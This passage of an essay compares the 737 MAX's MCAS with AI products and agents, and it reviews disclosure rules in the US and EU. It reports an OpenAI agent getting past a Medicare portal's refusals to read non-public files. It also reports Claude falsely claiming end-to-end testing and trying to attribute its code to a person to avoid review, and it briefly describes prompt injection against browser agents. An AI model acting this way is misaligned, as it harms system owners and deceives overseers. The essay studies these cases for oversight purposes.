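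| MCAS compares both vanes | Almost certainly prevented | Almost certainly prevented |
| MCAS keeps its g-force trigger | Very probably prevented | Very probably prevented |
| MCAS acts only once per high reading | Probably prevented | Probably prevented |
| Simulator practice with a false activation | Probably prevented | Probably prevented |
| MCAS described in the manual | Possibly prevented | Probably not, since the crew already had a warning |
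| Working disagree alert | Possibly prevented, by helping the engineers on the ground | Probably not |
| Proper test of the replacement vane | Prevented | No effect |
| Grounding after the first crash | Too late | Prevented |

Comparing the two angle-of-attack vanes is the most reliable of these safeguards, because it does not depend on what the pilots do. The crews would still have had a false stall warning and wrong airspeed readings, but earlier 737 crews had handled those.

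An opinion piece published by INFORMS (2019) raised a fair objection to this fix. If the two vanes disagree and the faulty one reads normal, MCAS will stay off even when the aircraft is close to a stall. The piece preferred Airbus's practice of using three sensors and following the majority. Failing to activate would be a serious problem on an aircraft that needs MCAS, but the MAX can fly and land safely without it, so staying off by mistake is far less dangerous than activating by mistake. A majority of three can also be wrong, as on Lufthansa 1829.

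The table separates the failure of disclosure from the failure of certification, which people often mention together. Putting MCAS in the manual might have saved Lion Air 610 but probably not Ethiopian 302. A correct hazard rating would have saved both by forcing Boeing to use the second vane, so by this test the certification failure was more important. Boeing's secrecy mattered mostly because of its effect on the regulator. If the FAA's engineers had understood the redesigned MCAS, they might have challenged the rating, although they shared many of Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

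An accident can be a system accident even if a single change would have prevented it. At Three Mile Island, fixing any one of the four failures would have been enough. Downer argues that engineers could have made one valve there nearly perfect at enormous cost, but could not have done the same for every part, so other combinations of failures would have remained possible. On the MAX, by contrast, the same repair would have dealt with the different faults in the two vanes.

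Dulac and colleagues make a related criticism of Perrow, arguing that he was too pessimistic because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Redundancy does add complexity, but engineers can also remove a hazard, limit it or loosen the coupling. They can put lifeboats on a ship without foreseeing every way it might sink. Likewise, a limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in total would have worked against either a miscalibrated vane from a Florida repair shop or a bird over Addis Ababa, even if Boeing had foreseen neither.

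## AI products and agents that act beyond what people have been told

MCAS followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, and anyone with the specification could work out how it would respond to a given sensor reading. AI researchers have still drawn lessons from it, because it had more authority over the aircraft than anyone had told the Lion Air crews. Users of AI products can end up in the same position. So can users of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser and little step-by-step direction, and the owners of the computers those agents reach. None of the AI cases below is known to have injured anyone, but they can be compared with the MAX by what people knew about the software and what they could do about it.

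### What AI researchers have taken from MCAS

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, uses MCAS as an example of "excessive automation", with high automation and low human control. He treats these as separate scales, whereas designers have long assumed that more automation must mean less control. A system can score high on both, as a surgical robot does when it lets a surgeon make finer cuts.

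Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as a major failure, and its employees wrote in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. This record does not support Shneiderman's explanation that MCAS was left out of the manual because its designers believed it could not fail. The reason for the omission matters for AI companies because an overconfident developer needs better tests, while one with a commercial reason to keep quiet needs to be required to disclose.

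Krti Tallam's *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) applies the case to AI agents. Tallam recommends several sensors instead of one, human intervention that the system does not resist, and control logic that people can see. Boeing made similar changes when it repaired the MAX.

Tallam also criticizes MCAS for following fixed rules instead of learning, but it is doubtful that learning would have helped. To learn, a system needs a signal that something has gone wrong, and the only angle MCAS received came from the faulty vane. A version that adjusted itself to that reading would probably have pushed the nose down harder. The fixed rules also had an advantage, since engineers could have used them to calculate how long a crew had before the stabilizer reached its limit, which nobody can do for software whose behavior changes as it runs.

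### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that a router would switch to a model that reasons for longer when a question needed it, as Fortune (2025) reported. In September, users who had picked a particular model, often the older GPT-4o, noticed that a different one was answering some of their messages.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 28 September that OpenAI was testing "a new safety routing system" (Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system could send a single message to a model that OpenAI thought would handle it with more care, then switch back. ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

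OpenAI had described this kind of routing earlier in September, but according to The Decoder it presented the routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Sensitive and emotional topics cover far more conversations than that. Boeing's description of MCAS had a similar flaw, because it fit a version that acted in fewer situations than the one on the aircraft. It is not clear whether OpenAI widened its router after the first announcement or described it too narrowly from the start.

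TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the routing off and often could not tell when it happened. One user complained that the menu for choosing a model was now "basically UI theater".

OpenAI had a good reason to be careful with people in distress, and a wrong switch affects only one reply. But naming the model on request helps only users who already suspect a switch. Other users have no reason to ask, just as a pilot who has never heard of MCAS has no reason to ask whether it is running.

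### Rerouted requests in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a similar problem in February 2026. Its new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, so automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent risky requests to GPT-5.2, an older model that was less capable of hacking.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, an undated page for developers, explains this rerouting and warns that the monitors may also flag legitimate work. When OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of one Codex program told users when their requests had been rerouted. OpenAI promised to add the same notice to its other programs within days. Until then, users of those programs could find out which model had answered only by checking the request logs.

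In a forum thread titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, one user posted a log from 12 February, a week after GPT-5.3-Codex was released, that lists GPT-5.2 as the model that answered. The user had already verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access to the newer model. A single log does not show how common the problem was.

The effect could also outlast the request that caused it, because OpenAI was checking whole accounts at the time. An affected account could get the newer model back only by joining a program for verified users. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. That would limit a mistake to one answer, much as Boeing's repair limited MCAS to one movement for each high reading.

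### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of a company choosing to hide what its software does lasted about a day. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. When Fable 5's filters judged a request about cybersecurity or biology risky, the model visibly handed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. For requests about building advanced AI systems, such as the software that trains large models, Anthropic wrote in the original card that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

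Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, only less well. Anthropic listed three ways of doing this:

- rewording the request before the model processed it
- adding values to the model's internal calculations that push its answers in a chosen direction
- applying a small, separately trained adjustment to the model

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the hidden version as a switch to a less capable model, but that contradicts the original card. A switch can leave another model's name in a log, as it did in Codex, whereas here even a user who checked the logs would have found nothing unusual.

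Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. That average could hide a large effect on a few customers. Suppose that all the affected requests came from 0.1 percent of organizations, and that these sent 0.1 percent of all requests. Then the share of their requests that got a weakened answer would be

0.03 / 0.1 = 30%

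AI developers probably send more requests than the average customer. If they sent 1 percent of the total, the share would be 3 percent, which is still enough to spoil a long engineering project without anyone knowing why.

Anthropic imposed the restriction because it did not want to speed up competitors who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. In a second post, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it kept the restriction secret because people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one could be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model sooner "with very few false positives".

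The argument about probing is sound, but the claim about false positives is hard to check. A researcher who gets a weak answer without notice has no reason to complain, so Anthropic would have heard about few of its mistakes. The researcher might also trust the answer and build on it, which is worse than a refusal.

Researchers objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Some critics objected mainly to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that it let the leading laboratory use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

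On 10 June Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It had disclosed the hidden safeguard on the day of release, whereas Boeing had MCAS taken out of the manual. Anthropic's customers could learn that the safeguard existed, but not when it was acting on them. MAX pilots who had read the November 2018 bulletin were in a similar position, though they could see the trim wheels turn.

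### Disclosure and controls that pass

The revised safeguard in Fable 5 does well on most of the five features used above to compare aircraft: independent inputs, the size of the action, disclosure, the means of stopping it, and time. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), updated on 11 June, the company describes what happens after the filter flags a request:

1. In the web, desktop and phone apps, Opus answers instead, and the user gets a notice of which model it was.
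2. Software that reaches Claude through the standard programming interface gets a refusal with a stated reason. Its developer can choose to have Opus answer such requests automatically.
3. In some other interfaces, Opus always takes over and nobody can change that setting, but the system records each switch.

The action is small and does not accumulate. The user knows about it before relying on the answer, and can reword the request or use a different product. The weak point is the input, because an automated filter alone decides which requests to flag. Anthropic admitted that it had put broad coverage ahead of precision, so the filter will sometimes be wrong. When it makes a visible mistake, the user gets one weaker answer or one refusal, and can report it.

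Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction, which shows that people can dislike what a product does even when they have been told exactly what it does.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a setting that lets users choose which websites Codex may reach in each project. Users set these limits in advance, so the limits do not depend on someone reacting quickly. Users can also redirect the agent while it works.

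### Changes that nobody intended

An AI product can also get worse by accident. In August 2025 a faulty software update made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers less intelligent or malformed for 56.5 hours and caused tool-use problems in the agent Claude Code, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison quotes. Anthropic reversed the update, then found that an older model had the same problem.

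An accidental drop in quality looks the same to a customer as a hidden safeguard, because in both cases the answers get worse and the model's name stays the same. After June 2026, any researcher who noticed a drop in quality had reason to wonder whether Anthropic had caused it on purpose. The hidden safeguard therefore also made accidental faults harder to diagnose. Lion Air's engineers had a similar difficulty when they treated the effects of the bad vane as separate problems.

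### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending.

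The website holds aggregate statistics for researchers, and much of the site is open to anyone. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on documents the government released in November, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. On the Medicare site it retrieved public and non-public data. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the government it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept its access.

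| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They start checking whether the report is correct | 87 |
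| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber authorities hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

The government's systems did not detect the agent's breach, and OpenAI found it only in a later search of old records. OpenAI's email about the breach went to an inbox for tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability", which may have made it look routine. The email sat unread for about 36 hours.

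Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent, which "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Both descriptions are fair, because the data was not very sensitive, but an agent that gets past a refusal on a statistics site could do the same on a site that holds medical records.

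In July, OpenAI mistakenly attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and numerous other platforms, according to Information Age. It then began an extensive review of "misaligned model activity", during which it found the Medicare breach. OpenAI might not have found the breach without the more conspicuous attacks, just as investigators learned of the Turkish Airlines altimeter's earlier faults only because the aircraft later crashed. There are probably other less conspicuous incidents that nobody has looked for.

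### The cases compared

| Case | Inputs | Size of the action | What people knew | How they could stop it | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's safety router | One automated judgment of the topic | One message at a time | A narrower description; the model's name on request | They could not | Users had to spot a change in the answers |
| Codex rerouting | Automated monitors | Could affect a whole account | A web page, logs and one test version with a notice | By verifying their identity, though this failed for one user | Immediate for anyone who read the logs |
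| Fable 5, hidden version | An automated filter | Weaker answers on AI development | A passage in a 319-page document | They could not | Possibly never |
| Fable 5, revised version | An automated filter | One answer from an older model, or a refusal | A notice, a stated reason or a recorded event | By rewording the request or going elsewhere | Immediate |
| Medicare agent | The task; the portal's refusals did not halt it | Read internal files and created one | The portal's owner knew nothing | Nobody was watching | 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for the owner |

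A 1978 scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranks automation in ten levels by how much it leaves to people. Shneiderman reprints the scale to criticize it. At level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether. Judged by what users learned, the revised Fable 5 is at level 7, ChatGPT's router at level 8 and the hidden safeguard at level 10.

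MCAS shows why a single scale is not enough. The pilots got no notice of it, which belongs at level 10, but they could interrupt it with a thumb switch, which is closer to level 6, where the person has a limited time to veto. ChatGPT's router was the reverse, because users could ask about it but not stop it. People need both notice and control as separate protections, because a crew that could stop MCAS still had to know that it was acting.

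### Whether people can step in

Pilots survive a dangerous automatic action only if they can respond in time, and on Ethiopian 302 they had less than four minutes. The Medicare agent was in the portal for perhaps an hour, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to recognize what had happened.

The delay matters because the effects last. Users can discard a bad answer, but nobody can undo the fact that an agent's developer has seen a file, and a test file stays on the server until someone deletes it. The MAX's stabilizer likewise stayed where MCAS had left it.

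More reviewers could not close a gap of this size. OpenAI's search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If a person spent one minute on each of a billion runs, the work would take

10⁹ minutes ≈ 16.7 million hours

or more than 8,000 people working full time for a year. OpenAI must therefore have used software to pick out the suspicious runs, and people can intervene only in what the software finds. An alarm that works while an agent is running would help more than a larger team reading records afterwards.

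The other approach is to make the agent ask before it acts. This removes the time pressure, since nothing happens until the person answers. It also makes the person a backup, like the pilot in Boeing's safety assessment, so the developer needs to know how often that backup fails. If one step in 10,000 were harmful and each approval took ten seconds, the person would approve harmless steps for about 28 hours, on average, before a harmful one came up. Bainbridge's objection to automation applies here, because people do badly at rare tasks they never practice.

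The person approving a step may also be relying on the agent's reports about its own work. The Fable 5 system card lists problems from Anthropic's own use of the underlying model. In one case Claude reported that it had tested some work end to end when it had not. In another it tried to claim that a person had written its code, which would have avoided a second review. A reviewer who trusts such reports is like the Ethiopian captain, whose speed display used data from the faulty vane. Independent evidence, such as a command log that the agent cannot edit, would serve the same purpose as the first officer's correct instruments.

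### Hidden by choice, or not foreseen

The cases differ in whether the company intended the behavior and whether it told people. Anthropic intended Fable 5 to give weaker answers without users noticing. OpenAI also intended its rerouting in ChatGPT and Codex but only partly disclosed it, and it was still building the Codex notices when the rerouting there began. The faulty update to Opus 4.1 was an accident, and Anthropic announced it.

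In the Medicare case, OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", and nothing in the released documents contradicts that. OpenAI did not foresee the breach, but it controlled when the portal's owner, Services Australia, learned of it. It knew by 12 August and told the agency 29 days later. Some delay was reasonable, because checking such a finding takes time, especially during a review of that size. Albanese still said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

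Boeing's case combined the two differently. Boeing intended MCAS to move the stabilizer and chose to leave it out of the manual, but did not foresee how crews would cope with a false activation. Perrow's question about careful people also applies to the Medicare breach, because an unintended action may still be one the developer should have expected. OpenAI had chosen to run the agent without the usual safeguards and with internet access. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had published its finding that its newest model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goal. That finding concerned another company's model, and the attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened, so OpenAI had a general warning about agents but perhaps no specific one about its own.

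The remedies differ too. A company that has deliberately hidden a function can end the secrecy quickly, as Anthropic did within days. A company cannot announce behavior it has not foreseen, but it can say what an agent can access, limit that access, and say how soon it would notice a problem and whom it would tell. Such limits work even against faults nobody predicted, as a cap on the stabilizer's total movement would have on the MAX.

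They have gaps, though. The Codex setting for approved websites protects only the owners of sites that the user leaves off the list, and a user researching Australian medical spending would probably have included the Medicare statistics portal.

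## Who checks AI systems before release, and what must be disclosed

The FAA had to certify the 737 MAX before any airline could carry passengers in it, but no US authority has to approve an AI system before its developer releases it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, expressly does not authorize such a requirement and instead directs federal agencies to design a voluntary check. Officials assess models' hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

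Thirty days may be enough for the check. The FAA had nearly five years between first hearing of MCAS and certifying the MAX, but key engineers worked from Boeing's documents and missed the redesign. Officials with access to the model itself might learn more in a month. But the check covers only hacking ability, which a tester asks the model to demonstrate. It doesn't cover what a model does without being asked, which is what made MCAS dangerous.

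Outsiders also cannot read the detailed rules for this review. Officials met the leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August to clear up confusion about them (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September a coalition asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing that Congress needs to see it while drafting its own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

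Three requirements would probably have exposed MCAS before the first crash: a full description of what it could do without a pilot's command, a test that included all the alarms a faulty angle-of-attack vane sets off, and a review of both by someone Boeing did not employ. Rules for AI can be judged by whether they impose the same requirements.

### Four mechanisms at Boeing, NASA and the AI companies

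Some researchers think AI companies resemble Boeing in more than a lack of rules. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to the drift toward failure that Vaughan described at NASA. They compare the Challenger launch, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and take four mechanisms from research on such failures.

| Mechanism | What it means | What they see at AI companies |
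|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who urge caution have to prove the danger | Rivalry between a few companies, and between the US and China |
| False assurance from prior success | People treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
| Structural secrecy | Divided work and reporting lines keep warnings from those who could act | Safety teams' findings may not reach or change release decisions |
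| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators come to collaborate with the companies they supervise | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

None of these mechanisms requires bad faith. Barkett and colleagues argue that people can follow every procedure and still drift, so safety teams, tests and written policies may protect less than they appear to.

The MAX fits some parts of the table better than others. Structural secrecy fits best, because the FAA group that set pilots' training never heard about the 2016 redesign, and the managers of the MAX program told investigators they had not known about the ten-second simulator result. False assurance fits less well, because MCAS had no safe flight record to reassure anyone when Boeing rated its hazards. The paper also claims that in all three cases people raised concerns through proper channels and others overruled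 them. But a colleague's reassurance ended the June 2016 doubt about MCAS, which is closer to a mistaken judgment than to managers silencing a warning.

Boeing's employees approved work on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA could take that work back or refuse to certify the plane. No authority has either power over US AI developers, so they have less independent oversight than Boeing had.

The more serious difficulty is how the researchers chose their cases. They picked three disasters because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, and they concede that the cases show how drift works, "not how often they end in failure". To predict anything about AI companies, one would need to know how common the four mechanisms are in organizations that never have a disaster. Suppose that one in ten organizations with a dangerous technology eventually has one, and that all of those show the four mechanisms.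 If 80 percent of the others show them too, the chance of disaster for an organization with all four is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12%

which is barely more than the average of 10 percent. If only 20 percent of the others show them, it is 36 percent. The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered, including aviation, rail and healthcare. Barkett and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem is universal. It also suggests that the 12 percent case is nearer the truth, since airlines rarely crash.

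They admit that "consistency is not proof", and that the same evidence could come from companies learning under difficult conditions. They propose distinguishing learning from drift by tracking how companies revise their safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety findings if the companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting. The test is a good idea but may give unclear answers, because safety findings and rival releases can come within weeks of each other. They also propose collecting accounts from researchers who left AI companies, but these would be biased too, since people who resign in protest are not typical of the staff.

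The paper therefore works better as a checklist than as a forecast. The most useful check is whether anyone outside the company can see what its systems do.

### What agent developers publish

Most public information about an AI system comes from its developer. The fullest source is usually the system card. It can disclose unprompted behavior, as Anthropic's did for Claude Fable 5, but the company decides what to test and what to include.

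*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used AI agents, with 45 items for each. Eight of the items concerned safety, and the researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56 percent), compared with about 8 percent of the other entries. Only four products had a system card that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Twenty-five of the 30 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers could document outside testing for only three.

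Testing a model without testing the whole agent can miss dangerous behavior that comes from combining the model with its tools, memory and permissions. Boeing's simulator tests had the same gap because they left out the sensor failure.

AI agents can act on bad input, as the 737 MAX did when a sensor vane failed. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Security researchers found that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, was vulnerable to this. Perplexity has published research on defenses, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no outside testing. Comet also doesn't ask for approval during a task, and users cannot easily step in until it finishes.

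Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that can run by themselves had no documented way, and on some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent at once. Website owners often know even less about the agents that visit their sites. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify where they came from.

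The researchers did not test the agents. A blank entry means only that they found nothing public, so a company may have run tests it never published. But an unpublished test does not help a customer or a website owner, just as the 2012 simulator result did not help the FAA. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23 percent replied. The index stops at the end of 2025.

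### The state laws

California and New York passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to disclose more, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the first two laws rely on developers' own reports, while the Illinois law also requires an independent audit.

The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when it releases a model. The report must include details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators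 were involved.

Nothing on the list requires a developer to describe what a system does without instructions. The assessments might cover this, but the public would get only a summary, which is also all the FAA received of Boeing's hazard assessment. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Either MAX crash would have met the threshold for deaths, but MCAS followed its designers' specification while acting on false data, which does not clearly fit any of the three categories.

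From 2028, large AI developers must hire an auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. It reports on whether the developer complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, but the law does not require it to test a model. Such an audit might well have cleared Boeing, since the Transportation Department's auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

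*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, as in New York, while California allows 15 days. The definition covers deaths or injuries from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach of June 2026 injured nobody and exposed little of value, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under this law. A separate rule comes closer to covering that case. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, but the public has no right to see them.

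The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the large-developer rules cover.

### The EU's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring what the MAX pilots lacked. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to give the organizations that use it instructions covering its capabilities, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. A provider that followed both articles would have had to describe a function like MCAS in the manual.

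These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or education. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers all the high-risk requirements, including both articles.

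The EU did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That duty would not have revealed MCAS, because every pilot already knew that the MAX had automatic functions. The Lion Air crews needed to know about MCAS specifically.

The Act also leaves gaps. A general-purpose agent counts as high-risk only if someone uses it for one of the listed purposes. For most of those purposes, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. The Act requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults as far as possible, but it does not prescribe a test that combines several of them.

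### The White House accord

In September 2026 the Trump administration turned to self-regulation. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this with the president's arrangement in June for the government itself to examine models.

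The accord has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the auditors' reports.

This structure might have alerted Boeing's leaders to the ten-second simulator result. But the accord imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, and does not specify what an auditor must test, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without checking whether it was designed to look for the right things.

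On 3 December 2026 the administration and the companies agreed that the companies would form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will only "aim" for the board committee to meet by 31 January. If they keep to these dates, outside auditors will start work a year before Illinois requires any, though under looser terms.

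### Which rules would have exposed an MCAS

| Rule or practice | Disclosure of what the system does unprompted | Test with several faults at once | Review by someone the developer does not employ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX certification (2017) | In fragments to the FAA, not in the pilots' manual | No | The FAA, which delegated much of the work to Boeing's staff |
| US aviation law since 2020 | Yes, including how the system can fail | No set test, but the FAA must check assumptions about pilots | The FAA |
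| System cards | If the company chooses | If the company chooses | Sometimes |
| California and New York laws | The developer's own risk reports | No set test | No audit |
| Illinois law | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | From 2028, for compliance and controls |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Must withstand faults, with no set test | For some systems |
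| Executive Order 14409 | Not to the public | Hacking ability only | Government, if the developer volunteers |
| White House accord | No | Left to the auditor | An auditor the company hires |

The middle column is the weakest. It mattered most for the MAX because a simulator test with a false vane reading could have exposed the mistaken hazard rating.

A comparable test for an agent would combine problems that developers usually examine one at a time. For example, a website might return false data while a tool fails and the person approving the agent's steps is busy with something else. Testers would record what the agent does and how long the person takes to notice. None of the rules in the table requires such a test.

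### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

The aviation rules work partly because an aircraft's design stays the same until the manufacturer gets a change approved, so a test from last year still applies. But AI companies update their models often, sometimes introducing faults they discover only afterwards. Tallam adds that modern models don't follow fixed rules and can respond in new ways, so an agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time.

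Airline pilots also train for emergencies and have to pass regular checks, while an AI agent's user may have no training. If Boeing was wrong to count on professional pilots to react within four seconds, a developer has even less reason to count on an office worker to catch an agent's mistake. Responsibility is also more divided for AI agents. Boeing answered for the whole MAX, but a business agent may combine one company's model, another's platform and a customer's settings. Staufer and colleagues note that in such cases the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model.

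No law sets a permitted failure rate for AI, and it would be hard to prove that a system met one. If an agent completes *n* independent test tasks without a harmful action, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about

3 / n

To show a rate below one in 100,000, the number aviation uses per flight hour for a "major" failure, developers would need 300,000 runs without one. That is feasible for software, but showing a rate below one in a billion would take three billion runs. Aircraft manufacturers don't test a whole aircraft for a billion hours either. They calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts, as with two independent vanes. Nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, so developers can only test it directly. They have to restart the count after every update, and the result holds only if the test tasks resemble real ones.

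### The case against certifying AI like an airliner

There are good arguments against certification. Mondaq warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, and that developers know things about their systems that regulators may not. The MAX supports the first point, since the FAA certified it under guidance that was almost 30 years old.

Requiring approval can delay fixes as well as mistakes. Anthropic announced the end of its hidden safeguard a day after releasing Fable 5, whereas Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system took six years. Large companies could also use safety rules to keep out smaller ones. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned of such an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

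These arguments are stronger against detailed technical standards and a single approval before release than against a duty to disclose. The disclosure duty in the 2020 aviation law applies whatever technology a system uses. A similar rule for AI agents could cover any action outside the user's request, and would not go out of date when the model changed.

Barkett and colleagues also propose measures suited to systems that keep changing. One is to release a model in stages, with new evidence of safety required at each stage and someone outside the release team able to stop it. Another is an independent investigator modeled on the NTSB, which publishes its findings in full and does not answer to the regulator. An investigator needs only access to the evidence, not a fixed design or failure-rate target.

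The FTC is investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, not the technical causes of an incident. After the MAX crashes, investigators from several countries read the same flight recorders and could dispute one another's conclusions in public. The equivalent records for an AI agent are usually the developer's logs, and outsiders depend on the developer to search them.
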